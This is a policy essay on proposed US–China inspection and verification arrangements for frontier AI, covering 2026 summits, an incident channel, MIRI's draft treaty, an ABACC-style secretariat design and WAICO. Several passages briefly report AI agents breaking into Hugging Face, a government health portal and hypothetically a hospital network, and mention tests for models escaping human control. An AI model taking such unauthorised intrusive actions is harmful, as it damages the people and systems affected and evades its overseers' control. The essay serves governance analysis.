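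An evaluator who watched the whole training run could answer questions that a test of the finished model cannot, such as whether the developer had trained a stronger version and hidden it. If both countries had such embedded evaluators and agreed on what they should disclose, the evaluators could report to a joint body, much as Brazil's and Argentina's national authorities report to ABACC. Neither government has yet secured that kind of access for its own evaluators, and each would need to do so, by law or contract, before it could promise the same access to the other country's.

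### The agreements of 2026

American and Chinese officials had already met for talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the choice of negotiators, who were generalists without technical expertise in advanced models or authority over them.

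When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new dialogue. China announced it as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had not published an equivalent statement by the time Asia Society wrote its briefing.

The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier responsible for trade negotiations with the United States, chaired the session. Neither leads a body that evaluates models. Their role gave the dialogue powerful sponsors but also tied AI to the state of the trade relationship.

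Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They also agreed to continue their dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November. The White House called it the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry was more guarded and, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, respected the American wording but continued to speak of artificial intelligence. Whichever term the two sides used, an inspection agreement would have to specify which systems it covered.

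The White House announcement of the incident channel gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

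Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If such agents had instead entered a Chinese hospital's network, the US government would first have had to learn of it from the company, then decide whether it was serious enough to report. Triolo argued that both countries would need rules requiring companies to report such incidents at home, an agreed threshold for alerting each other, and probably some dedicated technical staff.

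Such an alert could keep Chinese officials from mistaking the intrusion for a deliberate American attack. But the warning would come from the country where the incident began, and the channel would give China no right to examine the agents or the laboratory's records. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

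The governments also differ on how their bilateral talks, which both accept for now, relate to a universal agency. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson was asked on 28 September whether the talks would be enough for global AI governance and answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China is also promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Trump has declared that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

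#### Bessent's speech and the chip rule

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The speech, which *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers in detail, came closest to describing a job for the two countries' evaluators. For example, CAISI might explain how it tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and a Chinese laboratory might use that method on its own models. CAISI would not learn the result unless the laboratory shared it, and could not confirm which version of the model the laboratory had tested.

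Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rule was meant to limit Chinese companies' ability to rent time in data centres abroad on chips they cannot buy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The rule's effect will depend on how strictly American officials enforce it.

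China's Commerce Ministry objected that the restrictions broke understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended a pause on its own export curbs for several important minerals. This restraint suggests that Beijing wanted to preserve the trade truce, and with it the setting for the AI dialogue.

Under the chip rule, one country limits the other's computing power. Argentina and Brazil both accepted the same limits, so inspections gave each of them something in return for opening its own plants. Under present policy, if American inspectors counted the chips in a Chinese data centre, their counts could help their government tighten its export controls. China would need strong assurances about how the counts would be used before allowing them.

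#### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). According to Xinhua's account, carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer communication on the safety risks of AI and for humans to keep control of it. The Chinese summary also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

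American officials described firmer results the next day. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, although in September he had been reluctant to add any. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them.

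The military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments have also yet to define what counts as a major operation or how much human involvement they would require. The understanding is better evidence of a shared concern than of an obligation that either side could hold the other to.

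The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and preparations were continuing under the trade mechanism. As of early December, there appears to be no public account of the meeting, and it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They are likely to spend much of that meeting on tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.

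### What an inspection agreement would have to add

Neither government has announced a right to inspect. CAISI cannot require a Chinese developer to provide a model, and no Chinese evaluator has a right to enter an American laboratory. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would not change this. An agreement on inspections would have to specify which laboratories and data centres inspectors could visit, whether they could test models still in training, and what they could do if a company refused.

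The two countries also lack an agreed limit that inspectors could verify. The understandings on nuclear weapons and military decisions come closest, but CAISI's tests would help little in checking them, because the same model could recommend a strike to an officer or, connected to different equipment, launch one without human approval. An inspector would need to examine command procedures and records of who approved what, which either military would be very reluctant to show a rival. Evaluators could more easily check a limit on what companies may train or release. Trump's guardrails could contain such a limit, but nobody has published one.

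The United States and China have no joint staff to carry out inspections. ABACC has a permanent secretariat, while the AI dialogue has two senior political chairs and occasional meetings. If CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory reached different conclusions about the same model today, each would have to take the disagreement to officials in its own country, because the two governments have no shared office that could ask for a second test.

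## The case for a US-Chinese arrangement, before a universal agency or in place of one

Many writers think the United States and China should cooperate more on AI without waiting for other countries. Some would be satisfied if the two governments agreed on what their terms meant, while others want limits on training that outsiders could check. One detailed plan goes further and puts the two countries in charge of any later arrangement. No one comes closer to arguing that the two could do without a universal agency.

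### Why the two leading powers should begin

Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, made the early case for a US-Chinese arrangement in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They wrote that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing power to train the most sophisticated models. In their view, the two countries therefore had a short time to agree on guidelines before AI became part of every country's security system.

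The argument draws on the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals but cooperated where their interests matched. Each feared that terrorists might get hold of a bomb inside the other's territory, so they told each other how they protected their weapons. Both also feared that more countries would build bombs, so together they brought about the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and then brought most of the world into it.

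Kissinger and Allison expected plans for AI that start with a world authority to fail, because leading states would have to give up some of their sovereignty. The Soviet Union had rejected a similar plan, the Baruch Plan of 1946. They wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to begin with a private conversation, supported by an advisory group of scientists from both countries. Countries with advanced AI programmes would then hold formal negotiations aimed at creating an agency comparable to the IAEA.

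Nuclear history supports this order more than it supports the hope of moving quickly. The Soviet Union had the bomb by 1949 and the treaty followed nearly two decades later, in 1968, while the essay says AI is advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations. The essay also concedes that nuclear limits emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing, and that AI is much harder to observe. This may be why the first steps it proposes are conversations rather than inspections.

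Later writers have looked more closely at why the two governments would want to begin. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the governments don't need to trust each other as long as each sees a danger to itself. It says the Chinese Communist Party should worry that an uncontrolled AI could cause nationwide chaos and threaten the party's rule. The party probably believes it has control of China's own laboratories, so it has more reason to fear an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. Beijing would then want to know what Washington was doing to prevent this.

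Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue discussions on AI safety would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, makes a less competitive argument in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), where he writes that neither country can safely race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers.

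Self-interest of this kind gives rivals enough reason to talk, but less reason to open their laboratories. If American officials value the talks as a way to learn about Chinese weaknesses, Chinese officials have a reason to reveal as little as possible.

China's public position is consistent with starting with a US-Chinese arrangement. In September 2026 its Foreign Ministry called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But China still wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, so it has not endorsed a two-country arrangement as a substitute for a universal one.

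### From shared words to verified limits

The most modest proposal on the Chinese side comes from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. Liu Chong, who directs its work on technology and strategy, wants a minimum framework for managing AI risks that would survive even if competition between the two countries became fiercer. The Korean journalist 최, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, reported the proposal shortly after Xi's visit to Washington. Each country would keep its own industrial policy, its core technology and the parameters of its models. What they would share is a set of answers to questions such as these:

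- How much can an AI system do on its own before its autonomy becomes dangerous?
- Which kinds of behaviour by a model count as a security incident?
- When should a developer slow down training or stop it?

Liu would rather have a system that adjusts as risks change than fixed red lines, because he thinks the technology is moving too quickly for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and unsafe. But if the two governments agreed on his third question, when a developer should stop training, they would have not just a vocabulary but most of a rule, and would only have to promise to follow it. Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, since many of their best models are closed to outsiders. American negotiators might see that as a one-sided demand.

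Some work on vocabulary has already begun. CISS, the security and strategy centre at Tsinghua University, has held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terms. The two countries also appear to worry about similar things. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, read 44 government and company documents in their original languages and marked each passage that discussed a risk or a way of governing AI. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy.

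This is a useful list of subjects for talks, but the evidence is limited. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the most important American ones, Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force. They settled doubtful cases through discussion and did not formally measure how often independent readers agreed. Two governments may also both call for reliable systems but disagree about a particular model because they set very different limits on how often a system may fail.

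In their Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for the two countries to exchange testing practices. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a few risks, including cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The meetings would not cover export controls or Chinese access to American models.

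MacCarthy and Schonander insist that the exchange should not be a negotiation. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment to describe two countries that each take a precaution because they think it wise, not because the other has promised to do the same. Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but not whether to follow it.

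Such an exchange could start quickly because neither side would have to give anything up, but that also means inspectors would have no commitment to verify. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides might discuss red lines later, once they had built some confidence, and that the talks could grow into a network of specialists from many countries. They want even that network to stay out of regulation.

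The newsletter writer Bill Bishop proposes making the talks permanent in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*. Senior officials would meet every quarter in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, and working groups would continue between meetings. They would develop shared terms and measurements, and later offer other countries the norms that worked. Bishop drafted the plan with an AI model he calls Astra and doubts that politics will allow it. His working groups would provide some of the continuity that the official dialogue lacks, but would have no power to inspect.

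The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to consider slowing AI development. It proposed five results for the September talks, including an "AI red phone", and the two governments announced an incident channel later that month. It also proposed that they jointly define a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing down. The phrase comes from a post by China's state broadcaster that distinguished such threats from mere technological competition. A definition would help future inspectors look for something specific and leave ordinary commercial secrets alone.

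A working group would then discuss how each country uses testing and restrictions, and what China meant by a proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The proposal appears to be the closest either side has come to suggesting something like ABACC, although the Center treats it as an idea that needs explaining rather than a detailed offer.

The Center's remaining proposals are a statement by the two presidents and a commitment to publish research on keeping models under human control. The commitment could be worth making even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers might use American safety research in models they release worldwide.

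MacCarthy (2026) makes a bolder proposal in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* than in the commentary he co-wrote, which appeared the same day. He proposes that a neutral technical body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test models against the standards and certify those that passed. The United States could require sites that distribute models to demand a certificate before hosting a foreign model, and China might create a similar system or rely on the American one.

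MacCarthy's plan gives companies a reason to have their models tested, because a certificate could keep the other country's market open to them. He argues that each country is moving towards a ban on the other's models, and that cross-border access cannot last without security guarantees. American businesses would lose a good deal from a ban, since Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models. But the incentive applies only to models that a company wants to offer to others, so a laboratory that kept its most capable model for its own researchers would not need a certificate.

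Verified limits are the most demanding proposal, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of what a country might have to prove:

- Certain computers are only running existing models and are not training new ones.
- The model running on certain computers, including a company's internal ones, is a specific model that has passed agreed tests.
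- A training run is following agreed code and data.

Any of these could be promised in an agreement and then checked. Amodo, an engineering firm, builds equipment for such checks, so it has an interest in governments wanting them. It describes its system as a pilot and asks companies and governments which claims matter most to them. The engineers are therefore waiting for a political decision about what to verify, which the proposals for dialogue mostly postpone.

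### Whether two countries could be enough

None of these proposals includes the claim that a US-Chinese deal would make all other arrangements unnecessary. Anyone defending that view would have to build the case from two arguments that the proposals do include.

One argument for a US-Chinese arrangement is that if only these two countries can train the most capable models, an agreement between them would cover nearly all of the development that matters. Including 190 governments that cannot train such models would add very little safety. The other argument is that AI may change much faster than a universal negotiation can proceed, and an agreement that needs many governments to amend it could be out of date before it took effect.

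*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* turns these arguments into a draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

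The two countries would be the initial members of an Executive Council that sets policy and the budget. The council would act only when its members agreed, and either country could veto decisions by a technical body beneath it. The draft keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit at once, and the change would last for 30 days unless the council extended it.

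The limits apply to training computation, which the draft counts in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs.

| Size of a new training run | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | A ban, apart from exceptions for uses judged safe |

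The upper limit would restrict AI developers as soon as it took effect. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. To make secret training difficult, the draft would also require every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors to be kept in a declared and monitored building. A group of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

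#### Why this is parallel verification

A developer planning a training run between the two limits would have to give the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors representing the United States and China would together check on site that the code used only approved methods, and the run could start only after both sides had agreed in writing. The technical body could later ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if its behaviour was worrying.

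The technical body makes the plan a little like ABACC, but it would not make the final judgment on whether a country was complying. The inspectors at the site would represent their governments, either of which could refuse to approve a run. The technical body would pass information about declared runs to Washington and Beijing so that each could make its own assessment, using this information along with its satellites, informants and other intelligence. The draft's models for this are the American-Soviet missile treaties, which also left each side to judge for itself whether the other was complying. ABACC's inspectors, by contrast, report to a secretariat that both countries run.

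If an American inspector in Shanghai suspected that a run would use a forbidden method, he could prevent it from starting by withholding approval, even if nobody in Beijing agreed with him. That is a strong protection for a country that expects to be cheated. But the refusal would be an act of the US government, and China could respond by refusing to approve a run in California. The draft commits its members to a process for resolving disputes, but by then both runs would be on hold and each government would be defending its own inspector. A joint secretariat would take longer to stop a run, but it would be better placed to find out whether the first inspector had made a mistake.

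#### What the draft concedes

MIRI's team does not think two countries could make a pause last on their own. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore aims for worldwide membership. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions, and members might eventually act to disrupt a dangerous project.

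The plan would replace a universal agency that many states govern with one that two states govern. Other countries could join the council only if its members wanted them.

The argument from concentration also weakens with time. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years:

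100,000 ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1,235

Many more countries could afford 1,200 chips, which is one reason the draft would restrict research into better training methods as well as the size of training runs. Without such a restriction, a two-country deal would cover a shrinking share of the danger.

Production is concentrated too, but in different countries. By the draft's figures, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them. Even a two-power arrangement would therefore need help from Taiwan and the Netherlands from the start to track new chips.

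Negotiations between two governments can be slow. The START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of intermittent talks. A bilateral deal needs fewer signatures, but the argument that it would be faster depends on whether the two governments with the most to lose are willing to compromise.

### An illustration based on ABACC

The following design and its numbers are illustrative, and neither government has proposed it. It uses a joint secretariat like ABACC's instead of the separate national inspectors in MIRI's draft, and it lets both countries keep building advanced AI.

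#### The commitment

The two governments would make the same promise:

> No developer in our country will deploy a covered model, inside or outside the company, until it has passed the agreed tests. The developer will then run only the version that passed.

This is close to the second of Amodo's examples. A covered model might be any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the amount used for DeepSeek-R1. The two countries would review the threshold every year, because increasingly capable models would fall below it as training came to need less computing.

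A promise of this kind is attractive for a first agreement because evaluators already know how to test finished models. It would also cover models that a company keeps for its own researchers, which MacCarthy's certificates would miss. But it would not slow training, so it would fall well short of what MIRI wants. Inspectors would also have to establish that the model in use was the one that had passed, which may be the hardest technical part.

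#### Common rules and declarations

The tests would cover a short list of dangers, such as breaking into computer networks, helping with biological weapons and escaping human control. The rules would state how many tasks a model attempted, which tools it could use, how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities, and what score it had to stay below. Both sides could see the rules.

Each government would name one national authority. This would take some effort, because Asia Society describes divided responsibilities in both countries. The authority would declare every covered model, its test results, a digital fingerprint of the approved version and the data centres running it. The declaration would serve the same purpose as a nuclear plant's accounts of its nuclear material.

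#### Secretariat, evaluators and commission

A secretariat of perhaps 20 professionals, ten from each country, would keep the declarations and plan the visits. It could be based in Geneva, in line with Bishop's preference for Switzerland. An American and a Chinese official would alternate as its head each year.

The secretariat would send American evaluators to Chinese developers and Chinese evaluators to American ones. During a mission, they would work for the secretariat and report only to it. Each government would nominate evaluators from public bodies and universities, so no company would have to admit a competitor's staff. During a visit, they would pick some of the machines listed in the declaration, check the fingerprint of the model running on them, and repeat part of the test.

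The secretariat's workload need not be large. If ten developers each deployed four covered models a year, it would check 40 models. A team of four spending ten working days on each would use 1,600 evaluator-days a year. ABACC used 1,136 inspector-days in 2021, so the two bodies would be roughly similar in size.

A commission of four would oversee the secretariat. Each government would appoint one diplomat and one technical official. The commission would approve changes to the test rules and decide whether a country had broken its promise, and either decision would need votes from both sides.

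#### When a result does not match

Suppose a Chinese developer declares that its model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks. The agreed limit is 20. American evaluators give the model in use 100 new tasks from the same pool, and it solves 17. If the model were unchanged, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten, so the result is no cause for alarm.

If the model solves 30 tasks, it is over the limit, and chance would produce such a gap only about once in several hundred comparisons. The developer might have switched models or given the approved model better tools, or the two teams might have run the test differently. The secretariat would have to find out which, and it would need deadlines because the model might be in use during the investigation.

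| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The evaluators report the result to the secretariat, which tells the developer |
| 2–7 | The developer explains, and staff from both countries examine the records together |
| 8–14 | A mixed team of Americans and Chinese repeats the test |
| 15 | If the gap remains, the secretariat sends the results to the commission and to both governments, and the developer takes the model out of use |
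| 30 | The commission decides whether China has broken its promise, or reports that it cannot agree |

The step on day 15 would happen automatically. Because the two countries would have equal power on the commission, its Chinese members could block a finding against China, and there would be no IAEA to reach a separate conclusion. But those members could not stop the US government from seeing the results, and either country could suspend the agreement if the commission were still divided after 30 days. These rules would limit the damage from a deadlock, though one could still occur.

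Some events could not wait two weeks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and says both countries' leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. An evaluator who found a model breaking into a hospital's network would likewise use the incident channel at once, and the secretariat could investigate the cause afterwards.

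#### Room for other countries

The same design could come before a universal agency or replace one, depending on a few clauses. To prepare for a universal agency, the two governments could publish the test rules, let other countries send observers, and agree to hand over the declarations once the agency existed. To keep control, they could limit the commission to their own officials and give other governments only an annual summary. They would have to choose early, because American and Chinese companies would be more willing to declare their models if they knew from the start who might later read the declarations.

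## The case against starting with two rivals

Some critics of starting with only the United States and China would want more countries included from the first day, because they do not trust two powerful governments to police each other on everyone's behalf. Others think neither government will let the other's evaluators into its laboratories, so adding more countries would make little difference.

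### Breaches that suit both sides

A two-member inspection agency depends on each member wanting to expose the other's cheating. Suppose the United States and China promise to use only models that have passed agreed tests, and American evaluators find a Chinese company running an untested model for its own researchers. In the same month, Chinese evaluators find an American company doing the same thing. If the governments accuse each other, both companies have to stop. If they agree to keep quiet, both companies keep their models, and the rest of the world goes on believing that the tests protect it. Other countries might then be worse off than with no inspections, because without inspections they would at least know that nobody was checking.

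No prominent writer appears to have made this case against a US-Chinese agency, but the current relationship makes it plausible. The AI dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks, so either side could use a finding about a model to bargain for a tariff cut. Both presidents also rely heavily on getting along. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to NDTV. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the same outlet that Trump was Xi's "best option", because divisions within the US administration were driving the latest chip restrictions. A Chinese government that took this view would hesitate to embarrass Trump by reporting an American breach.

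Rivals usually like to expose each other's violations, which makes collusion less likely. Both governments benefit from silence only when both have something to hide, and each must then trust the other to keep the secret. So collusion is most likely when relations are warm, or when both countries want to exceed the same limit. The rules could make it harder by sending every failed test result to observers from other countries on the day the two governments receive it. Argentina and Brazil have a stronger protection, because the IAEA reaches its own conclusions about their plants.

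A universal agency would not remove the problem entirely. The IAEA can refer a breach to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A similar AI agency could announce that one of them had broken the rules, but the Council could not punish that country without its consent. The announcement would still be useful, because other governments could take precautions.

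### Countries that carry the risk

Critics argue that countries outside a US-China agreement are exposed to AI's dangers but have no say in which ones inspectors look for, how much risk is acceptable, or who hears about the results. In 2026 Australia said that an agent built by OpenAI had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September would have given Australia no right to a warning.

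António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the broader argument in Shanghai in July, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was speaking about AI governance in general, not inspections, but his objection would also apply to an agency with only two members.

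Other countries may also want computing power and access to models, which inspections alone cannot give them. The IAEA promotes civil nuclear technology as well as inspecting it, so a country that accepts inspectors can also expect help. Two countries that only inspected each other's laboratories would have no comparable help to offer.

Defenders of a two-country start can answer from nuclear history. Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported in Hatz's survey of nuclear comparisons, contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that the treaty became possible only after the two superpowers could destroy each other and had both decided that fewer countries should have the bomb. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share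 an understanding of what would make the competition stable. If they are right, including 190 governments in the talks would not produce an agreement that the two leading ones did not want.

The same history also supports the critics, because the treaty divided the world into countries that could keep nuclear weapons and countries that could not, which has caused resentment ever since. Emery-Xu and colleagues, also in Hatz's survey, warn that a club of technologically advanced states could create a similar hierarchy in AI. A club of two would be the extreme case. The two governments could reduce the resentment by admitting observers early, though observers without a vote may not feel much better represented.

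### Laboratories and computers that move

All the plants ABACC inspects are in Argentina or Brazil, and nobody can secretly move an enrichment plant to another country. But an AI company can rent computers abroad, as some Chinese companies already do. If an agreement covered only data centres in the United States and China, a developer could train its model in a third country and bring it home.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield uses the term "compute haven" for a country that attracts developers by imposing few safeguards, much as a tax haven attracts money. Every restriction the United States and China accepted would make such a country more attractive to developers. The host might simply want the investment and have no intention of undermining the agreement.

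One remedy would be to apply the rules to companies rather than buildings, with the United States and China each promising that no developer based in its territory would use an untested model anywhere. That would cover a Chinese company renting computers abroad, but inspectors could not enter the data centre without the host government's permission. The two countries would therefore need agreements with host countries almost from the start.

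Belfield proposes another remedy, controlling the supply of chips. He notes that each of the sensitive nuclear goods under coordinated export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips have between one and three. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a haven would have to keep buying new ones, and suppliers could refuse. However, the countries he lists as controlling the supply are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but not China. The remedy therefore depends on American allies, which suggests a different founding group from the two rivals in the ABACC model.

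Chip controls also work better on training than on what happens afterwards. Hatz reports a warning by Sastry and colleagues that a developer can publish a trained model's weights, which spreads the technology in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel. People in other countries can then run the model without repeating the training.

### Plans for a wider agency

Belfield's own plan, dated September 2024, is for an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check that members follow them, and share research and access to AI. It would grow out of cooperation between national evaluators, who would first run their own tests, then share data and agree on methods. Governments would adopt common standards at the international AI summits. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether a company had published the safety policy it had promised. Inspectors would visit data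 centres only at the last stage.

He pairs the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would export the most advanced chips only to countries the agency found to be following its standards. This borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which puts restrictions on nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards. The agreement would give nonmembers a reason to join.

Belfield expects that the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China. He thinks the chip controls these allies already share could encourage countries to take part. He also gives two reasons to include China: democratic countries should not be held back by rules that others ignore, and having every country at the frontier in one agency would lower the risk of one undercutting another. For anyone worried mainly about the race between the United States and China, these reasons are close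 to decisive, because an agency without China could not inspect Chinese laboratories.

His answer is partly that China could join later. Current export controls cut it off from the best chips, while the new agreement would let it regain access by meeting the standards. But Beijing might see this as accepting rules written by its rival's allies to get back goods that the rival had taken away, and the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that a country that is behind might reject such an offer.

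Trager and colleagues propose an alternative, discussed by Belfield, in which an international organisation would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. Modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, it would check whether each government regulated its own developers properly, so fewer foreigners would need to enter laboratories. But the plan requires a national regulator with power over developers, and CAISI cannot compel an American developer to do anything.

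#### China's organisation

China has already founded an international AI body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 9 November 2026, Xinhua reported that the organisation had 38 founding members and that China had become the first to ratify the agreement. Russia's government accepted it by a decree that took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk, a Russian business site. At the first summit, in Beijing, Iranian officials asked for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

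WAICO does not appear to be an inspection agency. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as aligning technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. China's Foreign Ministry emphasises practical help for developing countries. These aims would not prevent China from also agreeing to inspections with the United States, and WAICO could not replace those inspections without new powers.

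China says it prefers UN-centred governance, and WAICO's agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, but the organisation is independent. Critics who want a body that neither power controls would have reason to hesitate over one that China proposed and that has its headquarters in Shanghai.

Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO. According to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which relays the *South China Morning Post*, observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for AI and chips against China. The table gives the status of the main proposals in early December 2026, as far as public reports show.

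| Proposal | Who would take part | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson's agency under the UN | All states, after talks that the United States and China begin | No talks known; planned to open by 2028 |
| Belfield's International AI Agency | American allies, probably without China | Not founded |
| The American-led body that OpenAI's Chris Lehane backed | The United States, China and others | No founding talks known |
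| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China but not the United States | Agreement signed; China has ratified |

So a critic who wants a neutral body from the start cannot point to an existing one with the power to inspect. The allied plan and WAICO would each leave out one of the two leading powers, at least at first. Robinson's plan would include both, but they would have to negotiate with each other before anyone else could join, so it would face much of the same difficulty as a two-country arrangement.

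A universal agency could still begin modestly. The IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. An AI agency might likewise start by comparing test results that members chose to submit. It would then be no more intrusive than the talks between Washington and Beijing, and it would include more countries.

### Why either government might refuse

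Other sceptics think the argument about membership is pointless because they doubt that the United States and China will accept inspection under any arrangement. Chris McGuire, who thought the September results might be near the limit of what the relationship allows, pointed out that the United States leads in AI but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. A country that expects to catch up would probably be less willing to accept limits than one that had given up the race, because it would be giving up gains it thought it could make.

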